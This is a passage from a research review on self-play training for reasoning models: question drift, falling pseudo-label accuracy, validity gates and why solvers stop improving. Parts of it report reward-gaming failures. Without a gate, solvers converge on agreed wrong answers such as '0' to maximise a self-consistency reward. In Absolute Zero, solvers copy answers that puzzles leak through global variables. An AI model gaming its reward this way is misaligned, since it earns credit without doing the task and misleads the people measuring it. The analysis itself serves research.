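Li and colleagues ran R-Zero and tracked its repetition penalty alongside two measures of how often questions call for the same method. One measure compares new questions with those from earlier iterations, and the other compares questions within an iteration. Both measures rose during training, even though the penalty fell as if the questions were becoming more varied.

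They blame two limits of the penalty: it covers only one batch at a time, and it compares only wording.

Suppose a farm has chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs, and the question is how many rabbits there are. Another question asks how many cars are in a car park that holds 35 cars and motorcycles with 94 wheels. If x is the number of chickens or motorcycles and y is the number of rabbits or cars, both questions come down to:

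x + y = 35

2x + 4y = 94

The answer to both is 12. The questions share few phrases, so their BLEU similarity is low, but a solver that can solve one can probably solve the other.

R-Zero-style training produces many pairs of questions that pose essentially the same problem. Li and colleagues found three versions of a question about how many ways the letters of "MATHEMATICS" can be arranged with no two vowels next to each other. One began "Find the number of ways" and another "How many ways can you". Other questions differed only in their numbers, or put the same calculation into a new story.

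Li and colleagues also showed GPT-4o each new question with the three most similar earlier ones and asked whether it was a duplicate. For R-Zero, the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71 to 84 per cent. The percentages themselves mean little, because the prompt told GPT-4o to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt and to count two questions as duplicates if both used the same core method, such as the quadratic formula, as most exercises in a textbook chapter do.

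Part of the rise could also come from the growing store of earlier questions, since a new question is more likely to have a close match in a larger store. The measure of repetition within an iteration doesn't depend on the store's size, so its rise is better evidence that the proposer narrowed its range.

### R-Diverse: comparing methods instead of wording

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Diverse, first has a coding model translate each question into a short Python function that would solve it. The model replaces names such as "rabbits" with x and y and puts the numbers in the function's first line, so the rest of the code contains only the method. The chicken and car questions have the same method, a pair of equations.

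A second model turns the program into an embedding. R-Diverse then compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. It uses this similarity instead of BLEU to penalize repetition within a batch.

R-Diverse also keeps a memory of questions from earlier iterations, limited to those that passed its difficulty filter. If M is a new question's similarity to its closest match in the memory, and A is its average similarity to everything there, the proposer loses:

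memory penalty = ½ × max(0, M − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, A − 0.25)

The first term penalises near-copies of a single past question, and the second penalises questions of a type the proposer has already used heavily, even if they don't copy any particular one. If M is 0.9 and A is 0.45, the penalty is 0.3. The highest possible uncertainty score in R-Diverse is 0.5, so the proposer would lose more than half of its best possible reward.

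The penalty keeps pushing the proposer towards new kinds of question, so the solver could lose the ability to answer the old ones. R-Diverse therefore draws 30 per cent of the solver's training questions from the memory.

The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.07 |
| R-Diverse after three iterations | 50.68 |
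| R-Diverse after five iterations | 52.59 |
| R-Diverse without the memory penalty or replay | 49.62 |
| Without the memory penalty | 49.88 |
| Without the closest-match term | 50.60 |
| Without the average-similarity term | 50.64 |
| Without replay of old questions | 51.18 |
| Without the program-based comparison | 50.50 |
| Without translation into programs | 50.79 |
| Without embeddings | 51.05 |

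R-Diverse's 3.5-point lead over R-Zero is based on five iterations of R-Diverse and three of R-Zero. After three iterations each, the lead was 1.6 points. But more training did not help R-Zero, whose average had fallen to 42.9 by its fifth iteration, about the same as the untrained model's. With the 8-billion-parameter model, R-Zero scored 54.69 after three iterations, and R-Diverse scored 55.40 after three and 56.46 after five.

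Just over half of the 3.5-point lead came from two years of AIME, where scores varied widely. R-Diverse scored 2.2 on AIME 2025 after its second iteration, 16.0 after its fourth and 11.0 after its fifth. A 14-point swing on one benchmark moves the seven-benchmark average by 2 points, about as much as removing a single component usually did. The results therefore support the memory penalty as a whole better than they support any ranking of the smaller parts.

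R-Diverse reduced repetition. GPT-4o's duplicate rate fell from 59 to 53 per cent, even though the memory grew during training. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 47.5 per cent on the first iteration's questions to 39.0 per cent on the fifth's, so the proposer didn't reduce repetition by writing easier questions.

### Prism: rewarding neglected regions

Prism, a method from *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026), steers the proposer towards parts of mathematics that it has neglected, rather than away from past questions as R-Diverse does. Mishra mapped these parts by clustering the embeddings of about 12,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, into 128 regions. Prism therefore relies on human-written problems, although it doesn't train the solver on them.

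Prism assigns each new question to the region with the nearest centre. It keeps a running count for each region, in which older questions gradually lose weight, and carries the counts over from one iteration to the next. If v is a region's count divided by the average count, the proposer's reward is:

reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5 × e^(−v))

The difficulty score is 1 when 75 per cent of the solver's answers agree, and 0 when agreement is below 50 or above 90 per cent. A question with a difficulty score of 1 receives a reward of 6 in a region the proposer has never visited, about 2.8 in a region with an average number of visits, and about 1.0 in a region with five times the average. Because the bonus for less-visited regions multiplies the difficulty score, a trivial question receives no reward even in a region the proposer has never visited.

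Mishra also starts each iteration's proposer from the latest solver instead of the previous proposer, so that narrow habits don't accumulate.

Mishra then compared the questions from three proposers. Entropy measures how evenly each proposer spread its questions across regions. The third column below gives the number of equally used regions that would produce the same entropy.

| Proposer | Regions used, out of 128 | Equivalent number of equally used regions | Share of questions in the ten largest regions |
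|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 31 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 13 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 56 | 42.4% |

The comparison with the untrained model suggests that self-play training narrowed R-Zero's range of questions. Dineen and colleagues' measurements of R-Zero had no such baseline, so they could not rule out that R-Zero had simply inherited a narrow range from its starting model.

One region contained 951 of R-Zero's questions, nearly 50 times the average, which implies it held almost two fifths of the sample. Nearly all of them asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another. In four of the five published examples, the first polynomial is 1 + x + … + xⁿ, which equals (xⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(x − 1). It is divisible by x² + x + 1 whenever n + 1 is a multiple of 3, and by x³ + x² + x + 1 whenever n + 1 is a multiple of 4, so a solver that has learned this pattern gains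 little from another example.

The remaining question is which values of n make xⁿ + 1 divisible by x² + x + 1. None do, because the remainder is always 2, x + 1 or −x.

As Mishra acknowledges, Prism uses the same embeddings and regions to reward coverage and to measure it, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The drop in coverage from the untrained model to R-Zero is more persuasive than Prism's own figures because neither of those models had a reward based on these regions.

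Prism's solver beat R-Zero's on all seven mathematics benchmarks, by an average of 2.6 points. It scored 61.25 to R-Zero's 57.27 on AMC, and 56.62 to 52.94 on Minerva.

Mishra says the R-Zero scores come from a new run under the same conditions as Prism, but five of the seven match the R-Zero scores in Li and colleagues' table to two decimal places, and the average of all seven matches the 49.9 that Huang and colleagues published. Separate training runs rarely agree so closely, so some of these scores may come from earlier work with different settings.

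Mishra tested Prism's components only on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The coverage reward alone raised the score from 79.60 to 80.46. Starting the proposer from the solver, without the coverage reward, lowered it to 79.12. Using both raised it to 81.02. That gain is seven more correct answers, and the standard error of a single score is about 1.8 points, so chance could explain the gain. When Mishra changed the weight of the coverage bonus from 5 to 1 or 8, the solver did worse than R-Zero's.

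### Labelling problems by field

The most direct way to study topic drift is to label each problem with its field of mathematics, as Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025) did by hand in *OpenSIR*. In their system, one model both writes and solves the problems, starting from a single problem, "What is 1+1?" Each prompt for a new problem contains a past problem and an instruction to write a conceptually different one. The reward includes the embedding distance between the new problem and the closest earlier one.

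The researchers labelled problems by field, taking 50 each from the start of training, step 100 and step 200. They chose from 11 fields, and a problem could belong to several. Their labels on a shared set of problems had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Early problems came mostly from algebra, arithmetic and geometry. Calculus and optimisation appeared later, followed by trigonometry and statistics. A sample of 50 R-Zero questions covered only a few fields.

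This confirms, without relying on embeddings, that R-Zero's questions were concentrated. But the researchers labelled only one sample from R-Zero, so the labels don't show how its range of fields changed during training. The samples are also small. If 2 per cent of problems came from statistics, more than a third of 50-problem samples would include no statistics problems, so some fields that seem new may have been present from the start.

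A further experiment suggests that the diversity reward helped. OpenSIR's problems covered 5,914 distinct concepts with the reward and 3,328 without it. The solver's average on seven mathematics benchmarks was also higher with the reward, at 29.57 compared with 26.84. But the wider range may not last. In a single longer run, Kwan and colleagues found that topics had narrowed again by step 300, when the solver also stopped improving.

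The starting problem seems to have had little influence on which topics the proposer ended up on. When Kwan and colleagues started instead from a geometry problem or a hard competition problem, the final problems fell in much the same areas of an embedding plot. The model's own tendencies and the reward may matter more.

Mishra's examples of Prism's diversity include the "MATHEMATICS" question that Li and colleagues list as a duplicate. Both systems start from Qwen3 base models, and they may both write this question because it was a stock exercise in the text those models learned from.

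A difficulty reward can change which topics the proposer returns to. OpenSIR gives this reward only when between 50 and 90 per cent of the solver's answers agree. In one published problem, a company hires 10 people in a quarter and then 10 per cent more each quarter. The problem is valid, but the solver struggled with the powers and gave eight different answers. The proposer lost the difficulty part of its reward, so it had less incentive to return to geometric series, even though the solver needed practice with them. Kwan and colleagues recognise that a stricter limit excludes more valid problems like this one but also removes more invalid ones.

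A reward for harder problems could instead favour whichever field has the lowest success rate. *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark of problems that models write for one another, sorts them into six fields. Average success was lowest in discrete mathematics, at 82.5 per cent, and highest in probability and statistics, at 92.2 per cent. If a proposer's reward were 1 minus the success rate, then at these rates its average reward would be more than twice as high for discrete mathematics problems as for probability and statistics problems.

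The benchmark's researchers attribute this gap to the kinds of problem that models write in each field. For example, 17 of 19 models solved a topology problem by GPT-5.2 that needed advanced methods, but only 11 solved GPT-5.2's two-sentence question about colouring a 12-sided polygon. The topology problem is fairly routine for a model that knows the method, even though it looks harder. The benchmark involves no self-play training, so it shows only that a reward for difficulty could favour some fields.

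*Search Self-play* reports a balanced mix of topics throughout training. The paper identified the topics using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that infers topics from words that tend to occur together. But the proposer started from known answers that the researchers took from public datasets, so the datasets partly determined the subjects.

*A-RSI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) prevents topic drift by giving each family of tasks a fixed quota. Before training, a model writes a library of programs that generate questions about images, starting from task types such as geometry, charts, tables and counting. The solver's average on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.77 to 61.05 with 800 new tasks.

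Within the quotas, choosing tasks by their difficulty or the solver's ability worked no better than choosing at random. A solver can therefore improve without any change in the mix of subjects, at least over a short run. But training can never cover a subject missing from the library.

Labelling every problem in a training run would not be difficult. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, to sort more than 99 per cent of its target problems by topic and level. These were the problems the system was meant to solve, not the ones it generated, but the method would work for both. Labelling all 8,000 questions that R-Zero generates in each iteration, before and after filtering, could show whether the proposer or the filter causes the topics to change.

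### What embeddings and programs miss

An embedding mixes topic with wording, style and story. Two questions can have similar embeddings because both mention a farm, or different embeddings even though they require the same equations. Mishra notes that Prism's regions often, but not always, match familiar topics. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), in which a model writes practice problems for a particular coding problem, also warns that embedding checks don't prove that two problems are equivalent.

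A program is closer to the method of solution, but it gives only one method, and the solver may use another. Li and colleagues published three questions that ask for the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers:

| Given numbers | Answer |
|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | 3 |
| 5, 7 and 11 | 20 |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 54 |

Li and colleagues say that the programs for these questions would be nearly identical. But the first answer is obvious, because 3, 4 and 5 are already consecutive, while the others take some work. Programs may also look alike when the questions are unrelated and a person would need different ideas to solve them. For example, a program can answer many questions about "the smallest n" by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on.

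Translation into code can also hide mistakes in a question. R-Diverse prompts its coding model to guess the intended meaning of a flawed question instead of rejecting it. In one published question, a mayor gives each of 20 houses "a unique color" from a palette of 10, which is impossible if taken literally. Li and colleagues treat this question as another version of a sound one about painting neighbouring houses in different colours. They acknowledge that the approach also helps little with subjects that are hard to express as code.

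*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) proposes measuring how similar two theorems are by their connections in a network of theorems, rather than by their wording or code. In practice, a model would have to learn embeddings to estimate this similarity, so the result would depend on how well it learned them.

Researchers could test for a shared skill more directly by training a solver on one kind of question and measuring its progress on another. If practice on chicken-and-rabbit questions improved the solver's results on car-and-motorcycle questions as much as direct practice did, the two kinds would be the same exercise for that solver. These tests would take far more computation than comparing embeddings, but a small sample could show how often the simpler measures are right.

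## Do the problems stay well posed and their answers correct?

As R-Zero's training continues, fewer of its questions are well posed, and the majority answers it treats as correct become less accurate. Absolute Zero guards against wrong answers by running programs, but its proposer can still write puzzles that are trivial or reveal their own solutions.

### R-Zero's pseudo-labels

Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero's pseudo-labels with GPT-4o's answers on 200 filtered questions from each iteration. The share that matched fell from 79 per cent in the first iteration to 63 per cent in the third. The standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

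They also checked 500 questions with Gemini as the judge, and tested a version of R-Zero in which one network both poses and solves the problems. The table shows the percentage of pseudo-labels that were correct.

| Iteration | Two networks, GPT-4o as judge | Two networks, Gemini as judge | One network in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 32.6 |
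| 4 | not tested | 42.2 | 33.8 |

The two judges differ by 8 to 14 points, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but it falls steeply according to both. Huang and colleagues suggest that a single network does worse because it is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

*AERO* (2026) reports a similar decline in another self-play system, where only 35 per cent of majority answers were correct by the fifth and last round. An alternative labelling method did much better, but its accuracy fell too. The paper attributes the decline to harder problems.

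In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model used majority voting to label an existing pool of problems it had not written, and its labels became more accurate with each iteration. The decline in voting accuracy during self-play therefore probably comes from the changing questions.

However, label accuracy can't show whether those questions became harder or more often broken. If a question has two sensible readings, GPT-4o's answer may fit one and the solver's majority answer the other. The label is then counted as wrong, although neither answer is the only correct one.

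### A filter that keeps broken questions

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the validity of the questions separately in *Questioning the Questions*. They ran R-Zero for five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether 200 random questions from each round were valid. Invalid questions included those with ambiguous definitions, missing conditions or contradictory assumptions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth.

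R-Zero's filter made the problem worse. Only 27.64 per cent of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid, which matches 34 out of 123. If those are the actual counts, and the 123 came from the same sample of 200, the filter kept 89 of the 121 broken questions but only 34 of the 79 valid ones.

This can happen because the filter measures only agreement. As the solver improves, the filter rejects more of the sound questions as too easy, while ambiguous ones like the gardener question can keep passing.

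Huang and colleagues describe the filter as an implicit quality control. When they removed it, the solver's average score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning. But removing the filter also lets in questions that are too easy, so the experiment doesn't show that the filter improves quality.

A stricter voting rule can make the labels more stable. DiagEvo, the system in *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026), keeps a question only if the most common answer has a clear lead over the second. This removes questions with evenly split votes, where another set of samples could easily produce a different label, but it keeps a question on which the solver makes the same mistake six times out of ten.

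Training on broken questions also makes models perform worse. Li, Huang and colleagues trained one model on 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The model trained on the original set averaged 46.5 on seven mathematics benchmarks, and the one trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9. They instructed GPT-5.6-Sol to change the difficulty as little as possible, but a much stronger model may have improved the questions in other ways.

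### The proposer's own answers

R-Zero does not use the answer the proposer writes with each question, but Dineen and colleagues trained their solver on it. To check these answers, they had GPT-4.1-mini solve each problem independently.

In the first iteration, between 56 and 81 per cent of the proposer's answers were correct, depending on the model's size and the use of vocabulary dropout. By the fifth, the range was 32 to 39 per cent. Accuracy fell in all eight conditions, mostly between the first two iterations. For the larger model without dropout, accuracy fell from 81.4 to 45.5 per cent by the second iteration and to 38.0 by the fifth.

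This drop came as agreement among the solver's answers jumped. The proposer was getting more answers wrong even as its problems seemed to become easier. In one example, Sophie buys 126 seeds and plants 34 on Saturday and 58 on Sunday. The proposer said 92 were left, which ignores the seeds planted on Sunday. All ten of the solver's answers were 34, which is correct.

The larger model's proposer was about as good at mathematics after training as before, averaging 38.8 per cent on six benchmarks compared with 38.9 per cent. The drop in correct answers more likely happened because nothing in the published reward formula favours them. The prompt may also contribute, since it tells the proposer to output just the question and final answer, which leaves no room for written working. It can't explain the drop by itself, because it didn't change between iterations.

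Most of the answers that the solver trained on were wrong. Of the 946 problems that passed the filter in the smaller model's last iteration, GPT-4.1-mini judged 850 well posed, but the proposer had answered only 275 correctly.

That means 90 per cent of the problems were well posed, compared with 28 per cent in Li, Huang and colleagues' last round. Both groups trained Qwen3-4B-Base for five rounds, but they used different training recipes and judges. GPT-5.6-Sol may detect flaws that GPT-4.1-mini misses. Dineen and colleagues' published examples are also simple word problems, which leave less room for contradictory definitions. Giving both sets of questions to both judges would show how much of the gap comes from the judging.

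### Removing the validity gate

*Survive or Collapse* tests whether a better reward can make up for broken problems. Its experiments vary the reward and the validity gate separately. One network, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays both roles.

The main task is to predict the output of a Python program. The researchers repeated the experiments in a small purpose-built language with 15 operators, such as ADD, MAX and "greater than". For example, if x is 2 and y is 5, ADD(MUL(x, y), 3) gives 13. The model had never seen this language in earlier training, and every valid expression has exactly one whole-number output. If training collapses in this language too, ambiguous outputs and habits learned from Python can't be the cause.

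When the gate is on, a proposed Python program enters training only if it runs without errors and gives the same output twice. When the gate is off, any proposal in a readable format enters training.

The solver's reward takes one of two forms. The grounded reward is 1 for the true output and 0 for anything else. The self-consistency reward for an answer is the fraction of the 16 sampled answers that match it.

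The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. The researchers calculate that rate using either the program's true output or the output the proposer stated. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training, in per cent.

| Validity gate | Output used for the proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14 | 53 |
| On | True | Grounded | 71 | 61 |
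| On | True | Self-consistency | 67 | 63 |
| On | Stated by the proposer | Self-consistency | 67 | 60 |
| Off | True | Grounded | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Stated by the proposer | Grounded | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | True | Self-consistency | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Stated by the proposer | Self-consistency | 0.7 | 18 |

In Python, every run with the gate succeeded and every run without it collapsed, whatever the reward. With the gate on, a solver that never learned the true outputs during training performed almost as well as one that did.

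In the small language, only the solvers with a self-consistency reward fell well below their starting accuracy without the gate. Those with a grounded reward stayed close to it, because the language can't produce ambiguous outputs. With the gate on, solvers gained 7 to 10 points, but the test had only 150 problems, so the gains could be partly chance.

The paper calls the Python collapse irreversible. Once all 16 answers to every problem agree, GRPO barely updates the solver. But none of the runs restored the gate after a collapse to test whether the model could recover.

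In Python, a grounded reward failed without the gate. The proposer wrote programs whose output could change from one run to the next. For example, a program that turns a set of words into a list can put them in a different order each time. The solver might then give a reasonable answer and earn nothing. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but not fully why its accuracy fell from 14 per cent to almost zero.

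**Why broken problems can earn more.** Under the self-consistency reward, the average reward for a problem is the sum of the squares of the answer shares. Suppose eight of the 16 answers to a sound problem are correct and the other eight are all different. The shares are one half and eight sixteenths, so the average reward is:

(1/2)² + 8 × (1/16)² ≈ 0.28

Now suppose the program crashes and has no output, but the solver has learned to answer "0" whenever it is unsure. All 16 answers agree, so each earns the maximum reward of 1. The reward does not depend on the correct output, and the solver can repeat a stock answer more easily than a long calculation.

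Broken problems receive more reward than sound ones once the solver has settled on a shared wrong answer, so the reward does not keep their influence small. The gap between the solver's self-consistency reward and its true accuracy measures this effect. In the two ungated Python runs with this reward, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver's answers were almost always in agreement and wrong.

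### Why access to the truth can speed up collapse

Those two runs differed only in whether the proposer's reward measured the solver's success against the true output or the proposer's stated output. The run that used the true output collapsed in fewer steps, though we might expect the true output to help. The paper calls this the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

According to the researchers, a proposer whose reward depends on the true output concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, for which the solver's answers converge more easily. But the solver is rewarded only for agreement, whether or not the shared answer is correct, so it reaches complete agreement on wrong answers sooner.

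The proposer's reward does not correct this. That reward, 1 minus the solver's success rate, approaches 1 for every puzzle as the solver's accuracy approaches zero, so it does not push the proposer to write different puzzles. The true output affects what the proposer writes but never determines which of the solver's answers earn a reward.

The same combination of rewards reached 67 per cent with the gate on, so the paradox occurs only without the gate. It is also only about how fast the runs collapsed, since the two ungated runs ended at 0.2 and 0.7 per cent.

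The proposed mechanism is less certain than the result. The researchers also say that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems. If so, a proposer that writes clean programs should slow the collapse. Clean programs might matter more at the start and ambiguous ones later, but no experiment separates these stages. In the small language, the run that used the true output ended with higher accuracy, 38 per cent compared with 18. The paper reports only one result for each combination, so how much repeated runs would vary is unclear.

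### How many broken programs are too many?

The researchers also tested a leaky gate, which has a fixed probability of admitting each program that fails the check. They used the version in which neither reward depends on the true output.

If the check lets through 5 per cent of broken programs, they can make up much more than 5 per cent of the programs used for training. For example, if four out of five proposals are broken, about one in six of the admitted programs will be broken.

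With a 5 per cent leak, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate Python problems fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 per cent. Accuracy on the Python problems was still 65.1 per cent with a 20 per cent leak, but dropped to 0.4 per cent with a 40 per cent leak. Even with the 40 per cent leak, a broader average that included other tasks remained slightly above its starting level, so a researcher who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

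A late leak seemed more harmful. In one run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5 per cent. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent when the gate stayed strict throughout. The same leak did surprisingly little harm when it was present from the start. The difference could be a real effect of timing or ordinary variation between runs.

R-Zero can't simply adopt this gate for questions in ordinary language. Its own filter relies on agreement, which broken problems can distort. A learned judge could check the questions instead, but it would also make mistakes.

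### Correct answers to poor puzzles

Absolute Zero has a gate like the one in these experiments, so its answer keys are almost always correct. A key can still be wrong, for example, if a program with random behaviour happens to give the same output twice. A program that chose between two equally likely outputs would pass the gate half the time.

A puzzle can have a correct answer key and still give its answer away. Suppose a program stores the list [4, 7, 9] in a global variable, defined outside the main function, and the function returns True if its input equals that list. In an abduction puzzle, the solver sees this program and the output True, and must give an input that produces it. The solver can copy the list and earn the full reward.

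Zhao and colleagues saw leaks like this especially often in puzzles that ask for an input. They removed all global variables from the starting programs but not from later programs, so the leaks entered the buffer during training. They don't report how common the leaks became.

The proposer's reward discourages only the most obvious leaks. The proposer gets no reward if the solver copies the leaked answer in all eight attempts, but it gets 0.5 if the solver copies it in only four and fails the rest. The puzzle still joins the buffer in both cases.

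Zhao and colleagues kept global variables because removing them lowered performance on the self-play tasks. They suggest that the proposer couldn't learn properly when its reward was based on an altered version of its program. They also argue that a solver may still practise useful reasoning when the answer is visible. A simpler possible explanation is that they measured performance on the model's own puzzles, where scores would fall just because the puzzles no longer contained their answers.

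Other sound puzzles are poor practice because they are trivial, like the programs that just returned g(x), or needlessly convoluted. One published deduction puzzle asks whether "cookie" begins with "code". The program copies "code" into a second variable and adds a final length check, but returns False whether or not the check succeeds.

The solver's reasoning trace for this puzzle is also wrong. In it, the solver changes "code" to "codecandide" and concludes that the first comparison succeeds, which would make the output True. It then answers False, which is correct. Running the program confirms the answer, so the solver earns the same reward as it would for a correct trace.

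## Does drift explain why self-play stops improving the solver?

Drift probably explains only part of the slowdown. When researchers deliberately changed the problems, the solver's final score usually changed by only a few points. A solver can also stall because its answers become too uniform, which can in turn cut off the supply of useful problems.

Much of the case for blaming drift is that it occurs around the time the solver stops improving. R-Zero's questions became more repetitive and its pseudo-labels less accurate over the same iterations in which its scores levelled off. *Survive or Collapse* reports a similar coincidence in runs with a strict validity gate. One solver improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly by practising on stored problems until about step 440, when it stopped improving. Late in a comparable run, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's outputs entered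 the training pool.

The paper attributes this to the proposer running out of new problems. But the solver could also cause the shortage. If its answers to each problem become nearly identical, almost no problems fall within the difficulty band, however new they are. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change only the problems. Li and colleagues kept the solver in R-Diverse improving for five iterations, but their experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of the problems, because they changed the proposer's penalty and replayed old questions to the solver at the same time.

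### Old problems for a new solver

Dineen and colleagues tested this more directly, using questions from the fifth iteration of four runs with the 8-billion-parameter model: R-Zero alone, R-Zero with vocabulary dropout, and R-Zero with each of two entropy-preserving methods, KL-Cov and Clip-Cov. They had GPT-5-mini answer every question and kept only those where its answer matched the proposer's, 20 to 31 per cent of each set. They then trained a fresh copy of the 4-billion-parameter base model on each filtered set, making three passes through the data.

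The fresh model had never interacted with the proposer, and most of the remaining answers should have been right. Differences between the trained models should therefore come mainly from the questions.

| Source of the problems | Fresh 4B model, average of seven benchmarks | Original 8B solver, average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero alone | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| With KL-Cov | 39.4 | 41.6 |
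| With Clip-Cov | 37.5 | 41.5 |
| With vocabulary dropout | 41.3 | 43.8 |

The best fresh model was the one trained on the more varied questions from the dropout run, which scored 3.1 points higher than the one trained on R-Zero's questions. But more than 60 per cent of that lead comes from five extra correct answers, four on the 40-question AMC test and one on the 30-question AIME 2025. Most of the rest comes from Minerva, where the dropout model led by about 20 questions out of 272. The two models tied on MATH-500, and the dropout model was slightly behind on the 910-question OlympiadBench. Dineen and colleagues give no error bars for this comparison. The two training sets may also have differed in size, and three passes through a larger set would have meant more training.

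Training on R-Zero's narrow set of problems still raised the fresh model's average by 8.1 points. But when Dineen and colleagues trained the same base model on GSM8K instead, it averaged 38.3 on the same seven benchmarks. The model might therefore have gained much of the 8.1 points from almost any reasonable set of mathematics problems.

The original 8-billion-parameter solver barely improved over five iterations of R-Zero. Wrong answers may have limited its improvement as much as narrow questions did, because most of the proposer's answers were wrong by the end. The fresh model was not trained on most of those wrong answers.

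When a larger proposer wrote questions for a smaller solver during self-play, dropout lowered the solver's score. Yet questions from the larger model's dropout run later trained a fresh small model well. Dineen and colleagues attribute the lower score to a poor match between the questions written during self-play and the solver's ability. But the later test also used checked answers, which could explain the difference just as well.

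The reverse experiment would give a stalled solver new problems from outside. If the solver started improving again, the old problems were holding it back; otherwise, the cause would more likely lie in the solver itself. *Survive or Collapse* recommends adding outside tasks from time to time but doesn't test the idea.

### Changing Absolute Zero's proposer

Zhao and colleagues trained several versions of Absolute Zero on the 7-billion-parameter base model. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics scores.

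| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction puzzles only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction puzzles | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| No past puzzles in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No training in the proposer role | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Removing past puzzles from the prompt lowered the score by 3.0 points, and so did leaving out induction puzzles. That drop is more than two fifths of the full method's gain over the starting model, so the choice of problems seems to affect how much the solver learns.

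The solver kept 80 per cent of its gain when Zhao and colleagues stopped training the model as a proposer. Its puzzles could still drift, because the two roles share weights and the buffer kept growing, but the model was no longer rewarded for the puzzles it set. The proposer's reward therefore seems to have had little effect on the solver in this system, good or bad. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for one role may interfere with the other. The loss of 1.4 points is small enough that chance could matter, since five more correct answers on the two AIME tests would erase it.

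Chae and colleagues kept the reward but moved its peak to a 50 per cent success rate. The solver's final validation accuracy fell by 2 per cent, and policy entropy hardly changed. They conclude that adjusting the reward is not enough by itself.

The gains from *CompassPlay* suggest that some changes to the reward help, but in its theorem-proving experiments the benefit was mainly speed. Training with the new reward took 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours to match the number of theorems proved in 150 iterations with the difficulty reward. Better problems can evidently speed up learning, but they don't necessarily raise the level at which it stops.

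Zhao and colleagues also changed the drift's starting point by replacing the puzzles that the model writes before training with programs from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises. Coding scores started higher but plateaued at roughly the same level, and mathematics scores were lower. If weak starting puzzles had caused the coding plateau, better ones should have raised it. But the model kept adding its own puzzles to the buffer, so the two runs may have ended up with similar mixes of puzzles, which Zhao and colleagues did not compare.

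Model size also matters. On tests that resemble the training puzzles, the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to stop improving after about 200 steps, while the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models continued to improve. The small model may have reached its limit as a solver or been unable to write better puzzles. The same network writes and solves the puzzles, so this comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

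### Stopping the drift altogether

If harmful drift were the main cause of the plateau, freezing the proposer should help. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* tested this in long runs on 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The solver proved more theorems with a frozen proposer than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the theorems alone. But it proved fewer than with a trained proposer, because it soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen proposer could write.

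Training the proposer helped even without the guide, although its problems eventually drifted into long conclusions joined by "or". The researchers fitted curves to the results and estimate that this version would eventually prove 65.5 per cent of the theorems, compared with 67.1 per cent with the guide. That 1.6-point difference is only a little larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty in the fits. The guided version was ahead throughout, even before the unguided proposer's problems degenerated, so the degeneration can't account for the whole gap.

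In the version whose proposer had no guide and never saw the unproved theorems, the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that the content of the problems matters, but weaker evidence about drift, because the proposer never had a target.

The solver can also fail first and cause the proposed problems to stop improving. The same researchers trained the solver with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, and its answers quickly lost their randomness. It then solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward for either kind of problem, so it stopped learning, and the final result was essentially the same as with CISPO without self-play.

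Something similar may happen in Absolute Zero. Chae and colleagues found that entropy fell in both roles and was consistently lower in the solver than in the proposer. They didn't test whether this caused a plateau. Entropy can also fall without drift, as it did in Dineen and colleagues' training on GSM8K.

### Learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that self-play can continue only if the problems contain more and more structure that the model can learn. Harder problems don't guarantee this, because a proposer can make the same few patterns harder to recognise.

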